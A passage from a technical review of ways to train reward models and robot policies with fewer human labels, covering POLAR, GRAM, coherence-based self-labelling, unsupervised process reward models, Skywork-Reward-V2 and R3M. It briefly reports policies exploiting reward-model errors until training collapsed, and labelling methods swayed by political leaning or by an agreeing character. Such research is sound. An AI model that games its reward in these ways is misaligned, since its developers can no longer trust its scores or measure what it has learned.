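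POLAR's pretraining loss falls predictably with scale. In tests with five models of up to one billion parameters, ten times the computation reduced it by about 8%. This loss measures how well a model recognises authors, and the developers didn't fit a similar scaling curve for human preference.

### The reference answer as a hidden label

POLAR can't score an answer without a reference. For reinforcement learning, the developers used 1.25 million prompts, each with an answer by GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, and they note that no human annotators were involved. Supplying a reference amounts to judging it a good answer, so the policy received 1.25 million AI labels in addition to the 150,000 human rankings. A company training a model stronger than any it can get answers from would have to pay people to write the references, or choose them from its own model's answers.

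The accuracy test depends on the reference in the same way, since the reference in each question is the answer people ranked highest. This explains much of the paper's main comparison. On science and technology questions, the best earlier reward model scored 54.8% and POLAR scored 81.0%. The developers' own ordinary reward model also scored 54.8%. Adding references raised this to 77.4%, and pretraining added only another 3.6 points. In creative writing, references raised accuracy from 65.8% to 86.8%, and the pretrained model scored slightly lower, at 85.5%.

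Imitating the references worked much less well than using them in a reward. Supervised training on the same prompts and answers left InternLM3-8B at 56.44, about where it started, while reinforcement learning with POLAR raised it to 63.18.

One of the paper's examples shows how much POLAR depends on the reference's wording. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gives the right answer, three, in one sentence. POLAR's scores for some candidates were:

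| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Right answer in different words | −1.34 |
| Right answer after spelling out the word | −6.48 |
| Wrong answer in the reference's words | −9.52 |

Both reworded right answers scored higher than the wrong one, but showing the work lowered a correct answer's score by about 7 points. A policy trained on this score would therefore learn to copy the reference's format even where a reader would like an explanation. The developers report early signs that an answer to a different prompt can serve as the reference if it needs similar reasoning. This would make references easier to obtain and might reduce the incentive to copy.

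### Changing one fact in a caption

If the negatives come from other web pages or other authors, a model can often reject them without checking whether they are right. Li and colleagues avoid this by making each negative from the preferred text. A script changes a fact in a detailed image caption, such as the colour of a fence from red to blue. The original caption is the preferred answer and the edited copy is the rejected one. The script builds 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

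The reward model is a frozen Qwen3-VL, a network that processes images and text, plus a linear head. The head averages the internal vectors for the caption's tokens at an intermediate layer and computes a weighted sum of the result. For the two-billion-parameter network, training changes only 2,048 weights. The Bradley–Terry loss compares every original caption with every edited caption in each group of eight pairs.

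Li and colleagues also explain why the source of the negatives matters. Suppose each edit changes one fact in a caption, and 90% of the original captions have that fact right. Training with the edited captions as negatives then pushes the true version to score log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, above the false one. If the negatives are instead captions of other images, which are just as likely to be right about such facts, accuracy cancels out of the ideal score, as clear writing did for web pages, and the true and false versions get the same score.

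The experiments support this. A network trained only on captions of other images reached 99% accuracy on its own task but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a test based on human labels, slightly below the 56.3% for the network without reward training. A network trained on edited captions of the same image scored 58.2%.

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters and a frozen network, scored 73.3% on this benchmark and 72.4% on another, VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 72.8% and 65.8%. On a third benchmark, the same Qwen network scored 64.6% when prompted to write out a verdict, compared with 59.9% for the linear head. The method also relies on some labels, because Li and colleagues used Multimodal RewardBench to choose which layer to attach the head to. In the four-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer on the benchmark's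 main categories.

They then compared 15,000 edited pairs with 15,000 AI-labelled pairs from the existing RLAIF-V dataset. On those main categories, a linear head on the frozen network scored 57.4% to 58.4% with the edited pairs and 54.4% with the AI-labelled ones. But training the whole network on the AI-labelled pairs raised their score to 61.3%, so the edited captions are better only if the network is kept frozen.

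### Equal scores, different rewards

In the study's most useful experiment, Li and colleagues sorted the edited pairs by how much the edit lowered the score from CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter where the edit made the least difference. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the first head scored 59.7% and the second 60.3%. On questions about hallucination, where an answer mentions something that isn't in the image, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%.

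Because the network is frozen, a formula shows where such a difference comes from. Let d be the original caption's features minus the edited caption's features. With a simple penalty of strength λ on the size of the weights w, the best weights satisfy:

$$\lambda w^\star=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^\star\!\cdot d)\,d\big]$$

The right side is an average of the differences d that counts a pair more if the head is still likely to rank it wrongly. So the head's weights point towards whatever the script tended to change, and a different selection of edits gives different weights.

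A benchmark measures only which answer in each pair scores higher. Suppose one feature measures whether a caption has the main objects right, another measures whether it has the small details right, and two heads weight these features (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the better answer leads by 1 on both features, both heads rank the pair correctly. If it trails by 1 on main objects but leads by 1.5 on details, the score difference is −0.5 under the first head, which ranks the pair incorrectly, and +2.0 under the second, which ranks it correctly. A benchmark made mostly of the first kind of pair therefore gives the two heads similar scores. Two heads can also tie by making the same number of mistakes on different questions. On reasoning questions the order did reverse: the head that was worse on hallucination scored 63.4%, and the other scored 56.8%.

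CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit comes after the 77th token, so CLIP's score doesn't change. Li and colleagues drew the second quarter from these pairs. The two sets therefore differ in where the error occurs, and probably in the type of error, since captions tend to start with the main subject. In a repeat with the four-billion-parameter network, the head trained on edits that CLIP could detect scored higher on hallucination, 76.5% to 72.1%. Each result comes from a single training run, and 6.4 points is about 48 of the 749 hallucination questions.

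The comparisons also don't determine how length should affect the head's scores, because most of the edits keep a caption's length the same. The two-billion-parameter model's scores fell as answers got longer and the eight-billion-parameter model's scores rose, although both trained on the same kind of edits. As a result, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7% on a set of safety questions where length happens to predict the label.

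The edits also differ from the mistakes a policy makes. When the heads picked the best of 16 captions, their picks were no better at avoiding hallucinated objects than the policy's single most likely caption. Li and colleagues then trained a new head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. The new head reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object by 5.1 percentage points, but it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced. The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement, so the captions may not be more accurate in other respects.

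In a last variant, Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions over the policy's captions for the same images. The head learned to recognise human writing, which confirms a suspicion from the 2021 experiments with model-written text. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and the captions it picked had more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones.

### A contrastive loss alongside human labels

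A contrastive objective can also be added to ordinary reward-model training rather than used beforehand. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) do this in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, using pairs of answers already labelled by preference. Alongside the usual preference loss, they train the network to make its internal vector partway through a preferred answer more similar to the vector at a later point in that answer, and less similar to vectors from rejected answers. The later point acts as a goal, so the network learns features that indicate early on where an answer is heading.

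On mathematics benchmarks, this raised by up to 0.09 the probability that a correct solution outscores an incorrect one. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, accuracy rose by 2.3%. The features can also identify a solution that is going wrong before it is finished. When the policy solves a problem many times and takes the most common answer, dropping such solutions early saved up to 55% of the generated tokens.

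This method makes better use of the labels a developer already has, but it can't use unlabelled text, because it needs to know which answers people preferred. Nath and colleagues measured its gains at a fixed number of labels, so it's unknown how many labels it saves.

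## Reward models trained on a model's own judgements

A language model trained on a large part of the web can often predict which of two answers people would prefer. A developer can therefore have a model label the comparisons and train a reward model on those labels, which researchers call pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels record only what the model already treats as likely, whereas in contrastive pretraining the data determine the right answer, such as the true ending of a web page. Pseudo-labels therefore can't supply new information about what people want, but they can help a reward model use information that the pretrained network already contains.

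### Writing two answers before judging them

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the language model's output layer instead of replacing it with a reward head. The prompt contains a question, two answers and an instruction to return A or B, and the probability that the next token is A measures the model's preference for answer A. To score a single answer, the model compares it with a reference answer in both orders and averages the two results, because language models tend to favour one position.

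The first training stage uses pairs of answers with no preference labels. For a question x with answers y_a and y_b, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{pre}}=-\log\pi(y_a\mid x)-\log\pi(y_b\mid x,y_a)$$

In the first stage, the model learns to write the first answer, and then the second given the first. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is better. Wang and colleagues expect this stage to teach the model how answers to the same question differ. They simulated unlabelled data by hiding the labels of 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public preference dataset. In the second stage, the model trains on labelled pairs to predict the better answer, A or B.

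The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. If A is the preferred answer, the target is 90% A and 10% B. With Z_a and Z_b as the scores that the output layer gives the two letters, and ε as the 10%, the loss simplifies to:

$$L=-\log\sigma(Z_a-Z_b)+\varepsilon\,(Z_a-Z_b)$$

This loss adds a penalty for large score gaps to the Bradley–Terry loss. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.41, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.33 and a gap of 5 gives 0.51. The minimum is at 2.2, where the model assigns a 90% probability to the preferred response, and widening the gap further raises the loss.

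With an eight-billion-parameter Llama network, GRAM averaged 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 74.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. A model trained to predict A or B without the first stage or label smoothing scored 80.0%, so the change to predicting A or B accounts for over half of the gain. Removing only the first stage lowered GRAM's score by 3.9 points.

The clearest test at a small label count uses 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries and varies the unlabelled data:

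| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general pairs, summaries removed | 67.4 |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summaries | 71.6 |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

Unlabelled answers helped even when none were summaries, and helped more when all were. But the baseline is weak, at 6.5 points above guessing.

GRAM reached 75.6% with 3,000 summary labels, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on all 92,000. But the 3,000 figure understates how much labelled data GRAM used, because it had already trained on general preference labels, including comparisons of summaries. The starting network had also been through Meta's instruction tuning. When Wang and colleagues skipped the labelled stage and made the model choose a letter, it performed comparably. Much of the ability to judge answers may therefore have come from earlier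 post-training, whose human labels aren't included in these counts.

Reinforcement learning with GRAM also produced a better policy. GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to a standard baseline's 12.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the reward model had label smoothing but no first stage.

### Adding written reasons

In *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers added pseudo-labels and trained the reward model to write out its reasons before giving a verdict. Few preference datasets include reasons, so they first trained a separate "preference-proving" model, which takes a question, two answers and the verdict, and writes a justification. They trained it on 40,500 examples from Nvidia's HelpSteer3, which include feedback written by people.

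For each pair, the preference-proving model writes four justifications, and a formula selects one:

$$\text{score}=-\frac{\log\pi(\text{reasons}\mid\text{pair, verdict})}{\log\pi(\text{reasons})}$$

Suppose a justification that cites a specific error has a log-probability of −40 given the pair and −100 without it, for a score of −0.4. A vague justification, such as "this answer is clearer and more helpful", might have log-probabilities of −20 and −22, for a score of −0.91. The formula selects the justification with the higher score, which favours reasons specific to the pair.

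The reward model first trained on a million labelled pairs with these added reasons. It then went through three rounds of self-training:

1. The reward model judges 750,000 new pairs several times each, and the majority verdict becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The preference-proving model writes reasons for the verdicts.
3. The developers remove badly formed examples and keep the 500,000 pairs with the most confident verdicts.
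4. They add these pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model.

The new pairs came from Stack Exchange. The developers treated them as unlabelled and relied on the model's judgements instead of the forum votes that Anthropic and Qwen had used.

On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, the eight-billion-parameter version scored 85.7%. A model trained on the same million labels to predict A or B directly scored 79.2%. The pseudo-labels seem to have contributed little to the improvement, because a version trained on them without reasons scored 80.4%. A version trained with the reasons but without the million labelled pairs scored 82.6%. The written reasons were therefore more valuable than the pseudo-labels, and the model that wrote them had learned to do so from human feedback.

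After training on 1,000 labelled comparisons on science and engineering questions, GRAM-R² was 17.1 points more accurate than a model trained on those comparisons alone. But the comparisons came from HelpSteer3, which had already been used to train the preference-proving model, so GRAM-R² had benefited indirectly from many more human judgements of the same kind.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

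*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, which uses no existing labels. It searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another, and where a pretrained model can predict each label from the others.

One of their examples has four claims to mark true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The table shows four ways to label them. The probabilities are made up, and each is the model's probability for one label when it sees the other three:

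| Labels, in order | Probability of each label | Sum of logarithms | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.4 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.0 | 0 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.4 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.2 | 2 |

In the third row, honesty is harmless but so is cheating, so no familiar idea connects the labels and each is a poor clue to the others. The last row is the easiest to predict, since the model can just repeat "true", but it contradicts itself twice. The score for a labelled set D combines both considerations:

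$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labels})-\text{contradictions}$$

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a realistic dataset, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, favouring those that could contradict an existing label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels and keep the one with the best score.
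4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls, accept it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The method can revisit earlier labels, so it can correct a bad start. It averaged two to four steps per example. The repair in step 3 is necessary because Wen and colleagues set α between 20 and 50, which gives contradictions little weight compared with predictability. With α at 50, the last row of the table would have the highest score.

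Llama networks fine-tuned on the labels that the search produced did nearly as well as those fine-tuned on correct labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% for checking school mathematics and 90.9% against 92.0% for spotting common misconceptions. On Alpaca, a set of comparisons between assistant answers, the method reached 68.0%, while labels from individual crowdworkers gave 65.5%. The Alpaca test answers were majority votes of four people, so the model's labels predicted the majority better than one person's labels did.

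### 5,000 unlabelled pairs against 512 human labels

Wen and colleagues trained reward models for Claude using a version of the method suited to long texts. It splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. The claim to label was always that output A is more helpful, harmless and honest than output B.

On RewardBench, a reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 of Anthropic's production-grade human labels, by 15.2% when both were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% when both were built on Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of the advantage comes from having about ten times as many examples. With only 512 unlabelled pairs, the Sonnet model averaged 0.74, and the 6% margin implies that the one trained on 512 human labels scored about the same. The same calculation implies that Haiku's own labels were better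 than human labels even with equal numbers of examples.

The advantage shrank when both approaches used 5,000 pairs. The method was still slightly ahead with Haiku, but human labels gave a better average with Sonnet. The difference was clearest on the benchmark's difficult chat questions and mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. The human labels evidently contained information that the search couldn't find in the pretrained network.

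*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 follow-up on the Alignment Forum, found the same pattern when comparing self-made labels with correct ones. The two worked about equally well at about 2,000 examples, but correct labels worked better at about 30,000, probably because a long training run teaches the model new things as well as drawing out what it already knows.

Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with each kind of reward model. The assistants scored equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison doesn't show which assistant people would prefer.

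### Marking steps without an answer key

A reward model for mathematics can score each step of a solution instead of the whole, but the training labels are expensive because an expert has to find the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert with a language model's token probabilities, without checking the final answers.

They insert a plus sign after each step that is supposed to be correct and a minus sign after the first wrong one, and then read off how likely the model finds those signs. If step j is the first error, the score is:

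$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.3 after step 2 and 0.6 after step 3. The first error is then most likely at step 2, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability is 0.10 for step 1 and 0.11 for step 3, and the probability that the whole solution is correct is 0.16.

Gadetsky and colleagues improved these guesses by putting many marked solutions in one prompt, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. As with the row of four "trues" above, the score became misleadingly high whenever every solution had its error at the same position. After correcting for this, they trained a separate reward model to choose error positions with high joint scores. The trained model marks each solution on its own.

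The base model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, training raised the F1 score from 49.8 to 58.3 on school problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest competition problems. The starting scores are for the base model judging each solution separately.

When used to pick the best of eight solutions, the reward model scored 60.1%, and a counterpart trained on human step labels scored 60.0%. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while perfect selection would have reached 69.1%.

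In reinforcement learning with a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model as the policy, training against the reward model built on human labels collapsed within 50 steps, as the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward. Training against the unsupervised reward model ran to completion and produced a better policy than rewarding correct final answers did. With a general-purpose policy of the same size, however, training against either reward model eventually collapsed in the same way. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why the unsupervised one is more robust.

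### What a model can't label

All of these methods depend on what the starting network has learned. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, describe this dependence mathematically for methods that search for coherent labels. Their analysis also covers the case where some human labels are available. It starts from a standard guarantee, in which accuracy on new cases is at least the accuracy on N labelled cases minus a penalty:

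$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here P(π) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set of labels π, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the correct set has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, reducing the penalty to 0.1 takes about 10,000 labels (for δ = 0.05). If the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it takes about 100,000. Only the ratio between these label counts is useful. It shows that more human labels are needed when people's preferences are less predictable from the network's training.

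Wen and colleagues built an extreme test case in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because pretraining had not taught the model to judge poems by that rule, though a person with this preference could convey it with a few labels.

A model may also know the right answer but label by something else that stands out more. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), using political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When they asked for accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 points, even though the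 character was right only half the time.

The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the opinions received scores nearly as extreme as those for the mathematics. They tested prompting methods and simple classifiers on the network's internal vectors, but not the full search by Wen and colleagues. The tested method most similar to that search repeatedly relabels examples in the prompt. It resisted a misleading feature in one test on online comments, but not in the test on political statements.

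A model's systematic errors in judgement are harder to remove than a careless annotator's random ones. If three people each mislabel one pair in five at random, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if a model always prefers the more confident answer, it will give the same wrong label every time it is asked about a pair where that answer is worse. The majority votes and confidence filter in GRAM-R² therefore remove verdicts that change between samples, but not mistakes the model makes confidently.

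Consistent errors can even look like an advantage in small experiments. Wen and colleagues compared the model's own labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and the model's labels gave better results. They suspect that the model's labels fit its existing understanding of the task, which would make even the wrong ones easier to learn. A developer without correct labels would have no way to notice these errors.

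### People and models together

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to find and correct a model's errors. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and cleaned them in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People carefully verified a small "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set using similar gold examples in their prompts. The developers trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. They used the human judgements to direct further machine labelling to the reward model's weak spots. For each gold pair the model ranked wrongly, they fetched up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label next. They fetched fewer for pairs it ranked correctly, about four if it was 60% sure and one if it was 90% sure.

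The second stage was automated. Pairs could stay without further checks if the reward model agreed with their existing labels, and language models judged the rest again. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also filtered the data. This left 26 million pairs. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

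The developers measured the effect of each part of the method in a single round of the first stage. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved it by 0.9 points more than using language models without them, so some of the benefit of human judgement carried over to pairs that no person had checked.

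The information and tools annotators had mattered as much as whether they took part. Their labels added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to each question needs, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code.

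## Pretraining a policy's encoder before behavioural cloning

Robots and game-playing agents often learn from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Demonstrations are slow to collect, because a person has to perform the whole task each time. Pretraining the policy's encoder on images alone leaves less for the demonstrations to teach. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an encoder on frames without action labels. They can come from internet video, from the robot's own random movements, or from the demonstrations with the actions ignored.
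2. Attach an action head, a small network that turns the encoder's features into an action.
3. Either freeze the encoder or let it keep training.
4. Train on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. The loss is the squared error between the predicted and recorded movement, or minus the log-probability of the recorded key press.

The action head serves the same function as the reward head in a reward model. In both cases, no amount of human data can restore a feature that a frozen encoder left out.

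### Four objectives for the encoder

*CURL* (Laskin, Srinivas and Abbeel, 2020) makes two altered copies of each frame, for example by cropping it in two different places. The encoder turns one copy into a query q and the other into a key k, and has to match each query with its own key rather than the keys of other frames in the batch:

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(q_i^\top W k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q_i^\top W k_j)}$$

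This is InfoNCE with a learned matrix W in the similarity score. CURL was designed for reinforcement learning. The agent's policy uses the query encoder, which trains on the contrastive and reinforcement learning objectives together, according to *Depth-CUPRL* (2022), a drone-navigation system built on CURL. The matching task trains the encoder to keep features that survive cropping, but not to predict what will happen next.

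Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), from Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, instead matches a frame with one a short time later. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) implements it with a gap of three steps:

$$L_b=-\log\frac{\exp(y_t^b\cdot q_{t+3}^b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp(y_t^b\cdot q_{t+3}^{b'})}$$

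Here q is the later frame's vector, and y is a prediction of it from the earlier frame. A copy of the encoder computes q. Each update sets the copy's weights to a weighted average of their old values, which count for at least 99%, and the main encoder's weights, so q changes gradually. Stooke and colleagues pretrained encoders on expert demonstrations, froze them and used them in reinforcement learning agents. ATC gave better results than the other unsupervised objectives they tested.

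With either task, an encoder can still match frames by the colour of the kitchen wall. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, made this shortcut less useful by adding a negative from the same video. They take three frames in order, i, j and k, and require the first to be closer to the second than to the third:

$$L_{\text{time}}=-\log\frac{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}+e^{S(z_i,z_k)}+e^{S(z_i,z')}}$$

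The similarity S is the negative of the distance between two feature vectors, and z′ comes from a different video. If the three distances are 1, 2 and 3, the loss is 0.41. All three frames of one video show the same wall, so the encoder has to measure how far the activity has progressed.

R3M's second loss uses a written description l of each video, such as "putting the apple on the plate". A small network G scores how well the change from the first frame to a later one fits the description. The score should be higher for a later frame than for an earlier one, and higher for the right video than for another:

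$$L_{\text{language}}=-\log\frac{e^{G(z_0,z_j,l)}}{e^{G(z_0,z_j,l)}+e^{G(z_0,z_i,l)}+e^{G(z_0',z_j',l)}}$$

A further penalty keeps the features small and sparse. The training data was Ego4D, more than 3,500 hours of video of people cooking, socialising and assembling things. The data is partly labelled, because people wrote descriptions of the video, though not for training robots.

Masked reconstruction is the main alternative to contrastive objectives. The developer hides a set M of patches in an image, and the network has to fill in their pixels from the rest:

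$$L_{\text{mask}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\lVert x_p-\hat x_p\rVert^2$$

Training an encoder to reconstruct hidden pixels needs no negatives and no decision about which images match. However, every hidden pixel counts equally in the loss, so a chip in a cup contributes far less than a large area of wallpaper.

Nair and colleagues compared frozen encoders on simulated robot tasks. MoCo is a contrastive method that, like CURL, matches two copies of one image.

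| Encoder | Kitchen tasks, success % | Robot-hand tasks, success % |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| MoCo, trained on the same frames | 42.0 | 54.9 |
| MVP, trained by masked reconstruction | 27.0 | 51.4 |

The encoders in the first two rows use the same frames and type of network, so the 10-point gap comes from R3M's objective. In a separate test across all 12 tasks, removing the language loss lowered success from 62.4% to 53.2%, so much of R3M's advantage depends on the written descriptions. The masked encoder used a different type of network and additional video, so its low scores are weaker evidence about its objective.

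### Contrastive pretraining against image augmentation

All of these contrastive methods also alter the training images, which can improve a policy even without pretraining. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether pretraining still helps when ordinary behavioural cloning uses altered images too, in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*.

They divided existing methods into interchangeable parts: the input and the target that the encoder must relate to it, the type of loss, the image alterations, any extra network components, and whether the objective comes before cloning or runs alongside it. From these parts they built five methods:

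| Method | Input | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | a frame | another altered copy of it | contrastive |
| Temporal CPC | a frame | a frame eight steps later | contrastive |
| VAE | a frame | the same frame's pixels | reconstruction |
| Dynamics | a frame and an action | the next frame's pixels | reconstruction |
| Inverse dynamics | two successive frames | the action between them | prediction |

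SimCLR's objective is essentially the same as CURL's, and temporal CPC's is essentially the same as ATC's. Chen and colleagues left out the slow-moving encoder because it hadn't clearly helped in preliminary runs.

The ten tasks came from three suites. In the DeepMind Control Suite, simulated bodies run, reach or spin an object. Procgen consists of video games with freshly generated levels, and in MAGICAL a small robot drives or pushes shapes to set places. The baseline was cloning on images that were shifted by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees, blurred or recoloured, with the recorded action unchanged. The pretrained policies used the same alterations during cloning. The table shows a selection of average scores, which are comparable only within a row:

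| Task | Cloning, plain images | Cloning, altered images | SimCLR first | Temporal CPC first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (Control Suite) | 617 | 690 | 687 | 661 |
| Reaching (Control Suite) | 452 | 874 | 907 | 893 |
| Spinning (Control Suite) | 940 | 730 | 726 | 723 |
| Fruitbot, new levels (Procgen) | 2.2 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Miner, new levels (Procgen) | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| MatchRegions (MAGICAL) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
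| MoveToRegion (MAGICAL) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Altering the images usually changed the score far more than pretraining did. Pretraining gave a statistically significant gain in only three of the 28 comparisons between a contrastive method and the baseline in the full results. Chance alone would produce one or two such gains at the significance threshold used. Two of the three were on MoveToRegion, where behavioural cloning on unaltered images did just as well.

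Augmentation can hurt performance, as it did on the spinning task. The right action depends on the angle of a simulated finger, and rotating the image changes that angle without changing the recorded action. Pretraining didn't fix the problem, presumably because cloning still used rotated images.

Training with the contrastive objective alongside cloning, as DeepMind did for its Playhouse agents, gave less consistent results. Both contrastive methods raised the score on the running task to about 717, but temporal CPC lowered the MatchRegions score from 0.43 to 0.01.

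### Features for actions and features for rewards

Chen and colleagues suggest that contrastive pretraining works better for recognising objects than for choosing actions because images of different objects differ more obviously than images that call for different actions. A photo of a plane differs from a photo of a deer in background, colour and texture. In MAGICAL, a turn of a few degrees can change the correct action from left to right while barely changing the image. An encoder that captures the most obvious differences between frames may miss the small ones that determine the correct action.

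Which features are obvious also depends on the task. In the spinning task, where the background barely changes, SimCLR's encoder responded mainly to the moving objects. In the Procgen game CoinRun, it responded mainly to the background, whose shape shifts as the player moves, and less to the obstacles and the coin.

The researchers also plotted features from a VAE encoder on CoinRun. Frames clustered by the player's expected future reward, but not by the player's next action. Whether the coin is near is a coarse property of the scene, so a reward head might benefit from pretraining even where an action head doesn't.

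They tried to check this by pretraining the networks in GAIL, a method in which a discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's and thereby supplies a reward. Pretraining rarely helped, but a GAIL discriminator doesn't generally converge to a valid reward for the task, so the question remained open.

### Why other studies found larger gains

In *Representation Matters*, Yang and Nachum (2021) pretrained an encoder on large sets of mediocre behaviour from four simulated walking and running bodies, then trained a policy to clone about 10 or 25 trajectories from an expert agent. They report that pretraining raised cloning performance by a factor of 1.5 on average.

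Their best objective for cloning was attentive contrastive learning. It takes eight consecutive time steps, hides some of the states, actions and rewards, and passes the rest through a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The encoder's features for a hidden state must match the transformer's output at that position better than the features of other states do. Predicting the next state directly worked poorly, so the gain depends on the choice of objective. Chen and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that cloning doesn't benefit from pretraining.

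Policies using R3M had an average success rate over 12 tasks more than 20 percentage points higher than policies trained from scratch. Nair and colleagues used 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations for ten of the tasks and 25, 50 or 100 for the two robot-hand tasks. The gain was about the same at every size, so these sets were apparently too small to show how many demonstrations would make pretraining unnecessary. On a real robot, with 20 demonstrations and ten trials for each of five tasks, policies succeeded in 56% of trials with R3M and 24% with CLIP's features.

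The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Pretraining data | Demonstrations per task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Control Suite and Procgen | the demonstrations themselves | 250 trajectories, or about 110,000 frames | cloning on altered images |
| Chen and colleagues, MAGICAL | demonstrations plus 150,000 random steps | 5 (25 to 28 according to another passage) | cloning on altered images |
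| Yang and Nachum | large sets of mediocre behaviour | about 10 or 25 | cloning on raw states |
| Nair and colleagues | 3,500 hours of human video | 5 to 100 | cloning from scratch |

In the first row, pretraining used no new data and the demonstrations were plentiful, so a small gain is unsurprising. MAGICAL is a fairer test because it has few demonstrations and a lot of extra data. Pretraining still added almost nothing to augmented cloning on MatchRegions, although an encoder may learn little about purposeful movements from random ones.

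The apparent benefit of pretraining depends just as much on the baseline. On MatchRegions, SimCLR's 0.42 is 50% higher than the 0.28 from cloning on unaugmented images, which would look like a large benefit from pretraining if the augmented baseline were missing. Yang and Nachum's inputs were lists of joint positions and speeds, so image augmentation couldn't have served as a baseline. Nair and colleagues did use images, but they don't describe any augmentation for the policy they trained from scratch. Augmentation alone might therefore have produced some of their 20-point gain.

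All these studies also used software agents to produce most or all of their simulated demonstrations. People are less consistent, which could make good features either more or less valuable.

### Freezing the encoder or training it further

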